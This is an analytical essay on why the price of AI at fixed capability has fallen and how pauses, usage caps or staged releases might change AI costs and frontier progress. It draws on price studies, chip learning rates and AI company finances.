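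Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so companies that sell access to one can't charge much more than it costs to run, and its price should mostly reflect technical progress. They divided the price trend for open-weight models by the improvement in chips, assuming that the same chip performance costs 30% less each year. They attributed the rest to algorithms, which they define broadly to include better training data and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one).

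| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Part due to cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Apart from rounding, the first row is the product of the last three. The estimate of about 3-fold a year for algorithms is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 for the mock AIME. It also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only those that were the best value at each date, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper chips alone would produce. They think this is because many developers aim for other things, such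 as speed.

The part attributed to algorithms is a remainder, so it also includes anything else that gets more useful output from a chip, such as keeping it busy around the clock. A company with many customers can do that more easily, so some of this progress may depend on how much AI is used.

The two studies differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues' data end before the large price cuts of 2026. The mix of scores also matters. In their data, prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest, so a study that gives more weight to recently reached scores will find a faster decline. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because the 90% interval for the mock AIME (5- to 26-fold) easily includes 13, and the one for GPQA Diamond ends just below it, at 11.5.

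An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute its higher figures partly to its use of prices per token, which don't reflect the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use.

The cost of reaching any fixed score fell, but the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per question. This matters for the fourth premise, that cheaper AI brings more capable AI, because some frontier progress came from paying more for each answer.

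### New models bring most of the savings

Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) covers the whole market for text and code models instead of the cheapest model at each capability level. It estimates that the list price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A 13-fold fall is equivalent to 92%, but the two figures don't contradict each other, because Zhu's excludes changes in the number of tokens used per task and gives rarely used models the same weight as popular ones.

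Zhu had usage records from 2025 for 56 models. Among these, the price at constant capability fell about 7-fold over a year when each model counted equally and about 21-fold when models were weighted by use. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that prices fell much faster for typical customers than the list prices of all models would imply.

Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model, and prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Almost all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Half of the decline came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered Zhu's index, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and nano did. Genome sequencing costs also dropped suddenly, with the largest savings coming from new machines.

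Zhu also checked whether the benchmarks still measure capability. If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well without being more capable, and the price at fixed capability will seem to fall faster than it did. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test showed patterns consistent with such leaks. Without those six, the estimated decline shrank from 40% to 29% a year and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The ranking of models hardly changed, but a price index also depends on how far apart the models are in capability.

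### Price cuts and losses in 2026

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Roodman and Bye's figure of 0.04 cents per question probably includes this cut, since 0.04 cents would have bought fewer than 70 output tokens at the old price. Without the cut, the 725-fold drop would have been about 145-fold.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to more efficient models and software. It reports that new low-level code reduced the cost of serving a model by 20% and that other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together these would lower costs by about 30%. Other improvements may have contributed, but OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 only three weeks earlier, and production costs rarely fall by 80% in that time. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight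 models as another reason.

The average price customers pay per token also fell. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips 2026) reports that a token price index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to less than $1 in October. A similar index from Ramp, which manages corporate spending, fell 48% from its peak in February. Both indexes average over everything customers buy, so they fall when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no seller changes a price. They also fall when AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, reuse stored text, which sellers charge less for.

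Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rental prices for GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI models, rose in 2026 while token prices fell. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes the industry as "underwater", meaning that its expenses exceed what it can charge.

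Falling token prices and rising chip rents do not necessarily mean that losses grew. If the price of a token halves while the rent of a chip rises by 20%, a seller needs 2.4 times as many tokens from each hour of chip time to keep the same margin. Better software could provide some or all of that increase. Companies that own their chips or signed long contracts also do not pay the current rent. Still, in 2026 prices were probably falling faster than costs.

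Changes in margins can't explain much of the longer decline. Suppose a company used to charge twice its cost and now charges half its cost. Its price has fallen 4-fold with no change in cost. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of one year's 13-fold decline. Over three years, however, a 13-fold yearly decline compounds to about 2,200-fold, and the same 4-fold drop would be less than a fifth of that on the same scale.

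### Chip performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. This is close to the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year or so as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

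Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which accounts for about 16% of a 13-fold yearly price fall on a logarithmic scale. This share is approximate because Epoch AI uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real workloads seldom reach, and its prices include Nvidia's relatively high margin. Rental prices for chips can rise in the same year that newer chips offer more performance per dollar, because rents also depend on how scarce chips are. Silicon and lithium likewise became more expensive when demand for solar panels and batteries exceeded supply.

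### What to count as production

The right measure of AI's cumulative production depends on which activity builds the experience that lowers its costs.

Chips are the easiest to count. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates imply that the combined performance of all AI chips sold since the start of 2023 grew about 3.5-fold during 2025. This running total is a reasonable measure of experience in designing and making chips. But if chips are responsible for only about a sixth of the price decline, their production can't directly explain most of it.

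Tokens served to customers are closer to what people mean by using AI, and restrictions on deployment would affect them most directly. But the amount of useful work done per token varies. A token from a weak model in 2021 counts as much as one from a far more capable model in 2026, and a model that solves a problem in fewer tokens seems to have produced less. The number of tasks completed at a given level of performance would better match the price at fixed capability, but it is much harder to observe.

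If laboratories learn mainly by building models, the number of models trained might be the best measure of production. Prices drop when new models arrive, which fits this idea. But the count depends heavily on which models qualify. In Zhu's data, the number of models on sale above the median capability of January 2025 rose from 14 to 268 in 18 months, or 19-fold. The number above the 75th percentile rose from 7 to 258, or 37-fold. Any such count also gives an enormous training run the same weight as a tiny one.

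Spending on computing covers both training and serving. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in this spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But spending is an input, and it can rise simply because chips cost more to rent.

### Fitting Wright's law to AI

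With any of these measures, an analyst can calculate a Wright exponent by dividing the logarithm of the yearly price fall by the logarithm of the yearly growth in cumulative production. Phillips reports that token use is rising very quickly but gives no rate, so suppose that cumulative tokens grow 10-fold a year. With a 13-fold fall in price:

α = ln 13 / ln 10 ≈ 1.11

This corresponds to a learning rate of 54%. The table repeats the calculation for other measures with available growth rates. For spending, it uses the yearly growth rate as the growth rate of the cumulative total, which is correct if growth is steady. The last two columns instead use a learning rate of 20% and show the price fall that production would then explain.

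| Measure of production | Growth per year | Learning rate if production explains everything | Price fall explained at a 20% learning rate | Production share (w) at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens served (assumed growth) | 10-fold | 54% | 2.1-fold | 29% |
| Anthropic's computing spending | 4-fold | 72% | 1.6-fold | 17% |
| Chip performance sold | 3.5-fold | 76% | 1.5-fold | 16% |
| OpenAI's computing spending | 3-fold | 80% | 1.4-fold | 14% |

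The learning rates in the third column come from assuming that production caused the whole price fall. Sahal's identity implies that steady growth would produce such figures even if production had no effect on prices. All four rates are above the 5% to 40% range typical of most products. That suggests something besides production helped to lower prices, though AI's learning rate could also be unusually high, or the relevant kind of production could be growing faster than any measure in the table.

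The 20% rate comes from airplanes and may be wrong for AI. If it is right and tokens are the correct measure of production, usage explains a 2.1-fold yearly fall and leaves a factor of about 6 for everything else. That remainder may also depend on use, since customer revenue may pay for the research behind better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much algorithms contributed, but not whether the improvements would have come without a growing market.

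Reverse causation could explain the entire result of the first calculation. If customers responded to a 13-fold fall in price by using 10 times as many tokens, the exponent would be 1.11 even if nobody had learned anything from serving them. Customers have recently behaved in a way close to this. According to Ramp's figures, business spending on tokens was flat for two months in late summer 2026 while use kept rising. Constant spending gives an apparent exponent of about 1, as it does with a fixed budget for genome sequencing.

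A period when prices stopped falling might be more informative. If cumulative tokens grew 10-fold a year, a 20% learning rate would predict a 35% fall in the seven months to July 2026. Zhu's index rose by 5% over those months, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. This is some evidence against even a modest effect of token use, but sellers can keep list prices unchanged while their costs fall. OpenAI's 80% cut also came on July 30, probably too late to affect the result.

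## How the use of AI feeds back into its cost and capability

AI prices and AI use have moved together so closely that the price record can't show whether one drives the other. Examining how use could lower costs or improve models is more informative. Use could increase demand for chips, justify engineering that is worth its cost only with many users, supply training data and bring in money for research. Laboratories can also learn by using their own models, even without outside customers. A slowdown in public use would affect these five routes very differently.

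### Chip volume

When more people use AI, data centers buy more chips. A factory makes many chips at once on a silicon wafer, and at first a large share of them are defective. Engineers find and fix the causes as production continues, so each wafer yields more working chips. Higher volume also spreads the cost of designing a chip and building a factory over more chips.

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) provides the best-known estimates of this learning, covering seven generations of computer memory (DRAM) from 1974 to 1992. On average, costs fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, which is also the classic figure for airplanes. Firms also learned from one another, an effect economists call a spillover. An extra chip made by another firm, domestic or foreign, lowered a firm's costs about a third as much as an extra chip of its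 own.

A chip made by a rival adds only a third as much to a company's experience as one it makes itself, but its rivals together usually make far more chips than it does. If a company makes 10% of the world's chips, the other 90% adds as much to its experience as making another 30% itself would, so three-quarters of its experience comes from rivals. Restrictions on AI in one country would therefore slow this learning only to the extent that they reduced chip production worldwide.

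Irwin and Klenow also looked for experience carrying over from one generation of memory chips to the next, and found it in only two of the seven generations. If that is true of AI chips, a slowdown would have a limited effect on costs. If chipmakers sold half as many chips of one generation as they otherwise would have, they would miss one doubling of cumulative production, and the last of those chips would cost 25% more to make. The next generation would start at about the same cost as it would have without the slowdown, unless chipmakers postponed it because they expected fewer sales.

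These estimates are old, but memory is now a large part of the cost of AI chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked DRAM, at 63% of component costs, up from 52% in early 2024.

The recent record of AI chips also seems to fit a 20% learning rate, but it is weak evidence of learning. Combined with the 3.5-fold growth in cumulative chip performance during 2025, that rate implies about 50% more performance per dollar each year, and Epoch AI measured 49%. But steady growth would fit some learning rate whatever its cause. The calculation also spans several generations of chips, while Irwin and Klenow's 20% applies within a generation. The new designs and smaller transistors in each generation come largely from research.

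Much of the demand for AI chips also comes from outside the best-known chatbots. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, image generators and the systems that choose what people see on social media, among other things. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total for research and serving customers combined. If half of that served customers, closing its services would have idled only 5% to 7% of the world's AI chips.

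The leading companies' share is growing, however. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total and grew a third faster than the world as a whole, they would have about 40% after two and a half years. A restriction on their products would then have a much larger effect on chipmakers.

Cheaper chips lower the price of a given level of AI capability. They also help advance the frontier, because laboratories train models on them. A slowdown in deployment would have a gradual effect, because projects already under way would keep chip orders up for some time. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

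### Serving at scale

A company can pay engineers to make each answer cheaper, and their work costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A team that costs $10 million a year and reduces serving costs by 1% pays for itself only if the company spends at least $1 billion a year on serving. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, so such a team would have saved it $27 million.

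Anthropic invested in this kind of work by building software that assigns each task to the best-suited chip from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the software took years of investment and helps keep costs down.

Having many users also saves money directly. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory. It can batch requests from many users and read the parameters once for all of them. With only a few users, the chip does the same reading for fewer tokens. A company that loses half of a large user base can avoid most of this waste by turning off half its chips. But a very large model with only a few hundred users may not have enough traffic to fill a batch, so early access for a small group can be expensive per answer.

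Some evidence suggests that AI companies are getting more work from their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much. Some of this gain could come from chips with faster memory, and some from software that would have been worth writing even with fewer customers. The 1.8-fold gain is therefore an upper limit on what serving at scale contributed that year.

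A slowdown in use would weaken the incentive to find further savings, but it would not undo earlier ones, because an AI company keeps its code. Lockheed, by contrast, lost experience when skilled workers left. Laboratories also generate enormous amounts of text for their own purposes, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Faster serving software makes those attempts cheaper, so a laboratory would have reason to improve it even without customers. The main benefit of serving at scale is still a lower price for existing capability.

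### Usage data

Users can show a developer what people want from a model and where it fails. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes an early example at OpenAI. Researchers collected requests that customers had typed into a test page. Contractors wrote good answers to some and ranked the model's answers to others, and the researchers trained versions of GPT-3 on the results. The contractors preferred answers from a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

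A model that small is much cheaper to run, so the data greatly lowered the cost of an answer that people liked. But the test measured people's preferences, and the small model did not gain all of the large model's knowledge.

The experiment also needed surprisingly little data. The last stage of training used about 31,000 customer requests, and 3,000 testers could supply almost that many by typing ten each. A staged release might therefore provide most of the data of this kind that a laboratory needs, if the testers resemble later users.

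Revenue is a poor guide to how much training data a company gets. AI companies commonly promise business customers not to train on their data, and these are often the customers who pay the most. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay according to use, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports. ("S-1" is the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public.)

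Developers have also found training material that requires no users. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model to reason with mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Such problems are much less useful for teaching tasks without clear right answers, such as negotiating a contract or managing a project over several weeks. Data from real use probably matters most for those tasks, and a long restriction could delay progress on them. In other areas, a slowdown would probably have little effect on progress, since developers would keep the data they already had and later data tends to add less.

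### Revenue and investors

Customers also pay for research. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI. It estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

The strength of this loop depends partly on how much computing goes to research and how much to serving customers. The latest usable split for a leading American laboratory is for 2025:

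| Company and period | Research computing | Serving | Research share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts when they went public. Epoch AI calls the figures for Anthropic, which come from press reports, "somewhat speculative".

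Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.5 billion, $1.8 billion more than it spent on serving its models. That $1.8 billion would have paid for less than half of its research computing and none of its staff, and investors paid for the rest.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue from customers was $17.0 billion and its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue covered 97% of expenses, up from 46% in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing that quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year, when it spent $8.9 billion according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026).

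OpenAI depends more on investors. Its 2025 revenue of $13 billion covered 38% of its spending (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion the next year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it told investors to expect about $600 billion in computing costs, and by July that figure had risen to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

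So losing customers would directly hurt Anthropic's research budget, while OpenAI would suffer more if investors concluded that customers were not coming. Neither effect would be immediate. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That could cover about two years of spending at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue. But if its computing bill kept growing fourfold a year, that bill alone would use up the money in the fifth quarter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before costs.

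Lenders have financed AI infrastructure in the expectation of future use. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a construction program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The lenders expect Anthropic's lease payments to repay them.

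The terms of that loan give an idea of how much doubts about Anthropic's future can add to the cost of borrowing. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the chips, agreed to cover much of the possible loss on $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also last in line for repayment. On $10 billion of debt, the higher rate would add $275 million a year in interest. A law that made future revenue less certain could raise borrowing costs in the same way, long before any customer left.

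Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. It reached that conclusion during a boom, when much of the lending depended on guarantees from companies that sell to the laboratories. Lenders might not offer the same terms after a long restriction on AI use.

The effect on research budgets depends on the kind of slowdown. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because more people would adopt the existing ones. A short pause in new releases might therefore hardly affect research budgets. A lasting limit on use would affect them, especially if investors expected it to become stricter.

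A limit on one company would have less effect on the industry. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, so they could move to a rival and pay for its research instead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

Of the five routes, this one probably affects frontier capability the most. It also lowers the price of a given level of capability, because research on algorithms produces smaller models that match older, larger ones.

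### Moving chips from customers to research

Slower deployment might also speed up research for a time, because chips that no longer serve customers could run experiments or train the next model. This is plausible because laboratories are short of chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, even though capital spending by the big cloud companies was expected to reach nearly $700 billion that year.

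If Anthropic had moved all of its serving capacity to research in 2025, its research computing would have increased by roughly 66%, from $4.1 billion to $6.8 billion. That is a large increase, but it would happen only once. With computing growing 4-fold a year, Anthropic would normally get the same increase in about four and a half months.

The lead would disappear if losing customers then slowed the growth of research computing. The table compares a laboratory that diverts all its chips with one that carries on as before and grows 4-fold a year.

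| Growth in research computing after the diversion | Time until the lead is gone |
| --- | --- |
| 3-fold a year | 21 months |
| 2-fold a year | 9 months |
| None | 4 months |

These are upper estimates of the benefit, because a laboratory could not redirect every chip. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's models for their own customers, on machines OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI puts this extra capacity at around 25% of OpenAI's own. If use fell, the cloud companies could rent those chips to others. OpenAI would then lose little income from Microsoft because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, it stopped receiving a share of the revenue from Microsoft's service in April 2026.

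Some chips would also be too expensive to keep. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, about half of its computing bill. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long-term contracts. With fewer customers, Anthropic could save money by letting the short-term contracts end. The chips would return to the rental market, where other laboratories could use them for research.

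Chips spread across many data centers can be useful for AI research, because most research computing does not go into the final training of a model. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Much of the rest can consist of smaller jobs, which fit more easily on scattered chips.

The main limit on the argument is money, because an idle chip costs a laboratory as much as before but no longer earns anything. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. According to Kahn, it is committed to much of this kind of spending regardless of how much customers use its models. In the first months of a slowdown, these commitments would leave the company with plenty of chips for research, but later it would need the missing revenue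 to pay for them.

A brief deployment pause could therefore speed up frontier research slightly, particularly at a laboratory with a lot of cash. A restriction lasting years would more likely slow it down. To prevent that short-term speedup, a government would have to limit research computing as well as public use.

### The 2022 exchange on deployment and funding

Two commenters debated the funding question just after the release of ChatGPT. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on December 22, 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, asked why people who feared advanced AI so rarely tried to slow it down. She counted a decline in general AI funding as one way that progress could slow.

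The debate took place on an effective altruism forum, below a shortened version of the essay (peterhartree, 2022, in *Katja Grace*). Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, objected that Grace had grouped together very different measures. He proposed calling something "slowing down AI" only if it reduced how fast AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys the systems. Restraint in deployment would not automatically count under that definition.

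A commenter named Seo Sanghyeon replied that it would count, because less deployment would mean less funding, which would slow the improvement of the strongest systems. Seo asked whether Brundage thought that restraint would leave funding unchanged, that less funding would leave progress unchanged, or that the argument had some other flaw.

Brundage partly accepted both steps. He answered on Christmas Day that cheaper computing was important for AI progress but had mostly come from sources other than the deployment of the most powerful systems, such as general progress in semiconductors, investment related to video games, and less powerful AI like machine translation. He said spending on computing and researchers was only "somewhat tied" to deployment of the strongest models. Google, for example, got value from DeepMind through products like speech synthesis and could treat the laboratory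 as a long-term investment. He also argued that companies could be much more careful without stopping deployment or badly harming their own interests.

Brundage warned several times that this might change, and much of it has. Nvidia's AI-related sales grew more than fourfold in 2023, and by 2026 capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. Video games no longer account for much of the money going into the most advanced chips. His broader point about computing holds up better, since the five largest developers probably still used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

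His point about funding has become much weaker for companies that mainly sell AI. Anthropic now pays for almost everything with revenue from the kind of models whose deployment the two were discussing. OpenAI relies more on investors, but their willingness to invest depends on the sales they expect. Google can still fund its AI research from its other businesses. Even so, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they have less room to ignore revenue than they did in 2022.

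The argument about moderate restraint still holds. A laboratory can add safety tests or release a model in stages without losing many customers. Brundage was partly describing restraint of this kind, which would not reduce funding, while Seo was asking about restraint strong enough to reduce it. The finances of 2026 support Seo on the narrower question of whether a large cut in deployment would slow frontier progress through funding.

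Grace's essay also suggested that people who think about AI risk tend to assume that any feedback loop is arbitrarily strong. Using AI does bring in revenue that helps pay for more capable AI, but the effect is limited because part of the revenue goes to serving customers, part of the research money would come from elsewhere anyway, and extra research spending brings diminishing returns.

### Internal use

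A laboratory can use a model for months without selling it. Its researchers can have the model write code, run experiments, look for errors and produce training material for other models, and they gain experience with it as they do. A count of tokens served to the public would exclude this use, so it could stop rising during a deployment pause while the laboratory kept learning.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about once a month. This rate can't last long, because twelve such doublings would multiply use about 4,000-fold. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the researchers make progress.

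Anthropic expects a large effect. Rijo reports that Anthropic wrote in a November 2026 update to its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would bring extra safety rules into force. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan, and reports Anthropic's view that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. A company about to sell shares has a reason to sound optimistic about its technology, although this statement was a warning in the section on risks rather than ordinary advertising.

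AI could write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up the laboratory's progress much. If programming is a third of the work on a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, a project that took 100 hours now takes 70, because the other 67 hours of work are unchanged. The speed-up is about 43%, and it would be smaller if people had to check the code or wait for chips to run their experiments.

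AI developers' internal use of their own models could both advance the frontier and lower the price of a given level of capability, since a model can help design a stronger successor or a cheaper version of itself. Restrictions on public use would not directly limit internal use and could even increase it by freeing chips. In the longer run, developers still need money to sustain it, and Anthropic's money now comes mostly from customers. If AI begins to speed up research dramatically, slowing public deployment will affect the frontier less than it would today, at least until developers run short of money.

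### From cheaper AI to more capable AI

The fourth premise of the argument for a slowdown is that cheaper AI leads to more capable AI. One reason to believe this is that a lower price per token lets a model do more work on each task, such as reasoning for longer, checking its answer or trying several approaches.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of attempts, and a computer can recognize a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

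1 − 0.9^k

If running the model becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget buys ten attempts instead of one, which raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to 65% without any change to the model. In practice the gain is often smaller, because the model tends to repeat the same mistake on each attempt. Without a reliable way to check answers, it may also be impossible to tell which attempt was right.

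Benchmark scores since 2024 fit the idea that more reasoning improves capability. *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning models use many more tokens per answer, and few people would have paid for them at token prices from several years earlier. However, developers were also improving their training methods and spending more on computing, so the extra points did not all come from cheaper tokens.

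Cheaper computing also lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same budget. This especially helps reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate many answers.

But the growth in training has come more from larger budgets than from cheaper chips. *Trends in AI* gives these rates for the strongest language models:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| Computing used to train a model | 5-fold |
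| Cost of training | 3.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, better chip performance per dollar accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training computing, and higher spending accounts for the rest. This split is approximate because the three figures cover somewhat different years. If chips had stopped getting cheaper but budgets had grown just as fast, training computing would still have grown more than 3-fold a year, compared with only about 50% a year if budgets had stayed flat while chips kept improving.

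A slowdown in use would therefore affect frontier capability more by reducing research budgets than by keeping computing expensive, and the price at fixed capability can fall quickly without much effect on the frontier. A small model that matches last year's best score is very useful to customers, but does not by itself solve problems that last year's best model could not. If a laboratory continues its research but releases nothing new, the frontier can advance while the public sees neither better models nor lower prices.

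Price cuts can even hinder frontier research. A company whose costs have fallen can lower its prices, keep the same profit on each sale and perhaps sell more. But if it lowers them only because of competition, it may have less money for its experiments, which cost as much as before. Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new models and discounts to customers reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million. Growth in use more than made up for this, but it might not if use were restricted.

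## What pauses, staged release and slower rollout would do under each law

The mixed law can estimate how a slowdown would affect the cost of AI, given a guess for w, the share of the cost decline that production causes. Epoch AI estimates that the price at fixed capability falls 13-fold a year. Assume also, without direct evidence, that cumulative production Z, counted in tokens, grows 10-fold a year. If production causes the whole decline, w is 1 and the Wright exponent α is 1.11. If it causes half, which is roughly the midpoint of the wartime estimates, α is 0.56. With a 20% learning rate, α is 0.32 and w is 0.29. Under Moore's law, both are zero.

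Suppose also that cost falls in step with price, that α and m stay the same, that producers share all their experience and forget none of it, and that the policy changes only how much AI people use. Several of these assumptions are doubtful, and relaxing them changes the results a lot.

### A complete stop in use

If everyone stopped using AI for a time T, ln Z would miss out on growth of gT, which would leave ln c higher by αgT. Costs normally fall at a rate of αg + m a year, so the delay is:

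delay = αgT/(αg + m) = wT

A 12-month stop would delay cost declines by 12 months under Wright's law and not at all under Moore's law. The delay would be 6 months if w is 0.5 and 3.5 months if w is 0.29. With w at 0.5, AI would cost 3.6 times as much as it would have at the same date without the stop.

That gap would be permanent if use restarted at its old level and grew 10-fold a year from there. But use might instead jump to the level it would have reached without the stop. Cumulative production would then rise from a tenth of its normal level when the stop ended to 91% a year later, because the missing output would be a small part of the total. With w at 0.5, costs would be 5% higher at that point, a delay of about a week. A jump that large is unlikely after a long stop, since companies would need time to build data centers and customers to change how they work. Still, some catching up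 is likely, so wT is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### Capped use and slower growth

A cap on use is much milder than a stop. When Z grows steadily, production runs at a rate of gZ a year, so a cap at the starting rate, gZ₀, gives:

Z = Z₀(1 + gT)

The cap would have little effect at first, but after one year Z would be 3.3 times its starting level instead of 10 times, and after two years it would be 5.6 times instead of 100 times.

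Halving the growth rate for good would mean that use grew 3.2-fold a year instead of 10-fold. Cumulative production would eventually grow at the same slower rate, and the yearly fall in price would be:

13^(1 − w/2)

The 13-fold yearly fall in price would shrink to 3.6-fold under Wright's law, about 7-fold with w at 0.5, and 9-fold with w at 0.29. It would stay at 13-fold under Moore's law. The slowdown would take time, because use would start from its old level and only gradually drop below the path it would otherwise have followed. With w at 0.5, the price would still fall 9-fold in the first year.

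This is how many months behind costs would be after one year of each policy:

| Policy | w = 1 (Wright) | w = 0.5 | w = 0.29 | w = 0 (Moore) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No use at all | 12 | 6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Use held at its starting level | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Growth in use halved | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the restrictions lasted three years and w was 0.5, costs would be about 13 months behind under the cap and 7 months behind with growth halved.

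### Staged release

Suppose a laboratory withholds a new model from most customers for a time T, and that the model would have made up a share s of all production during that time. Total production over the period would have been Z₀(e^(gT) − 1), so the delay removes s times that amount. Compared with an immediate release, the cost at the end of the delay is higher by this factor:

(1 − s(1 − e^(−gT)))^(−α)

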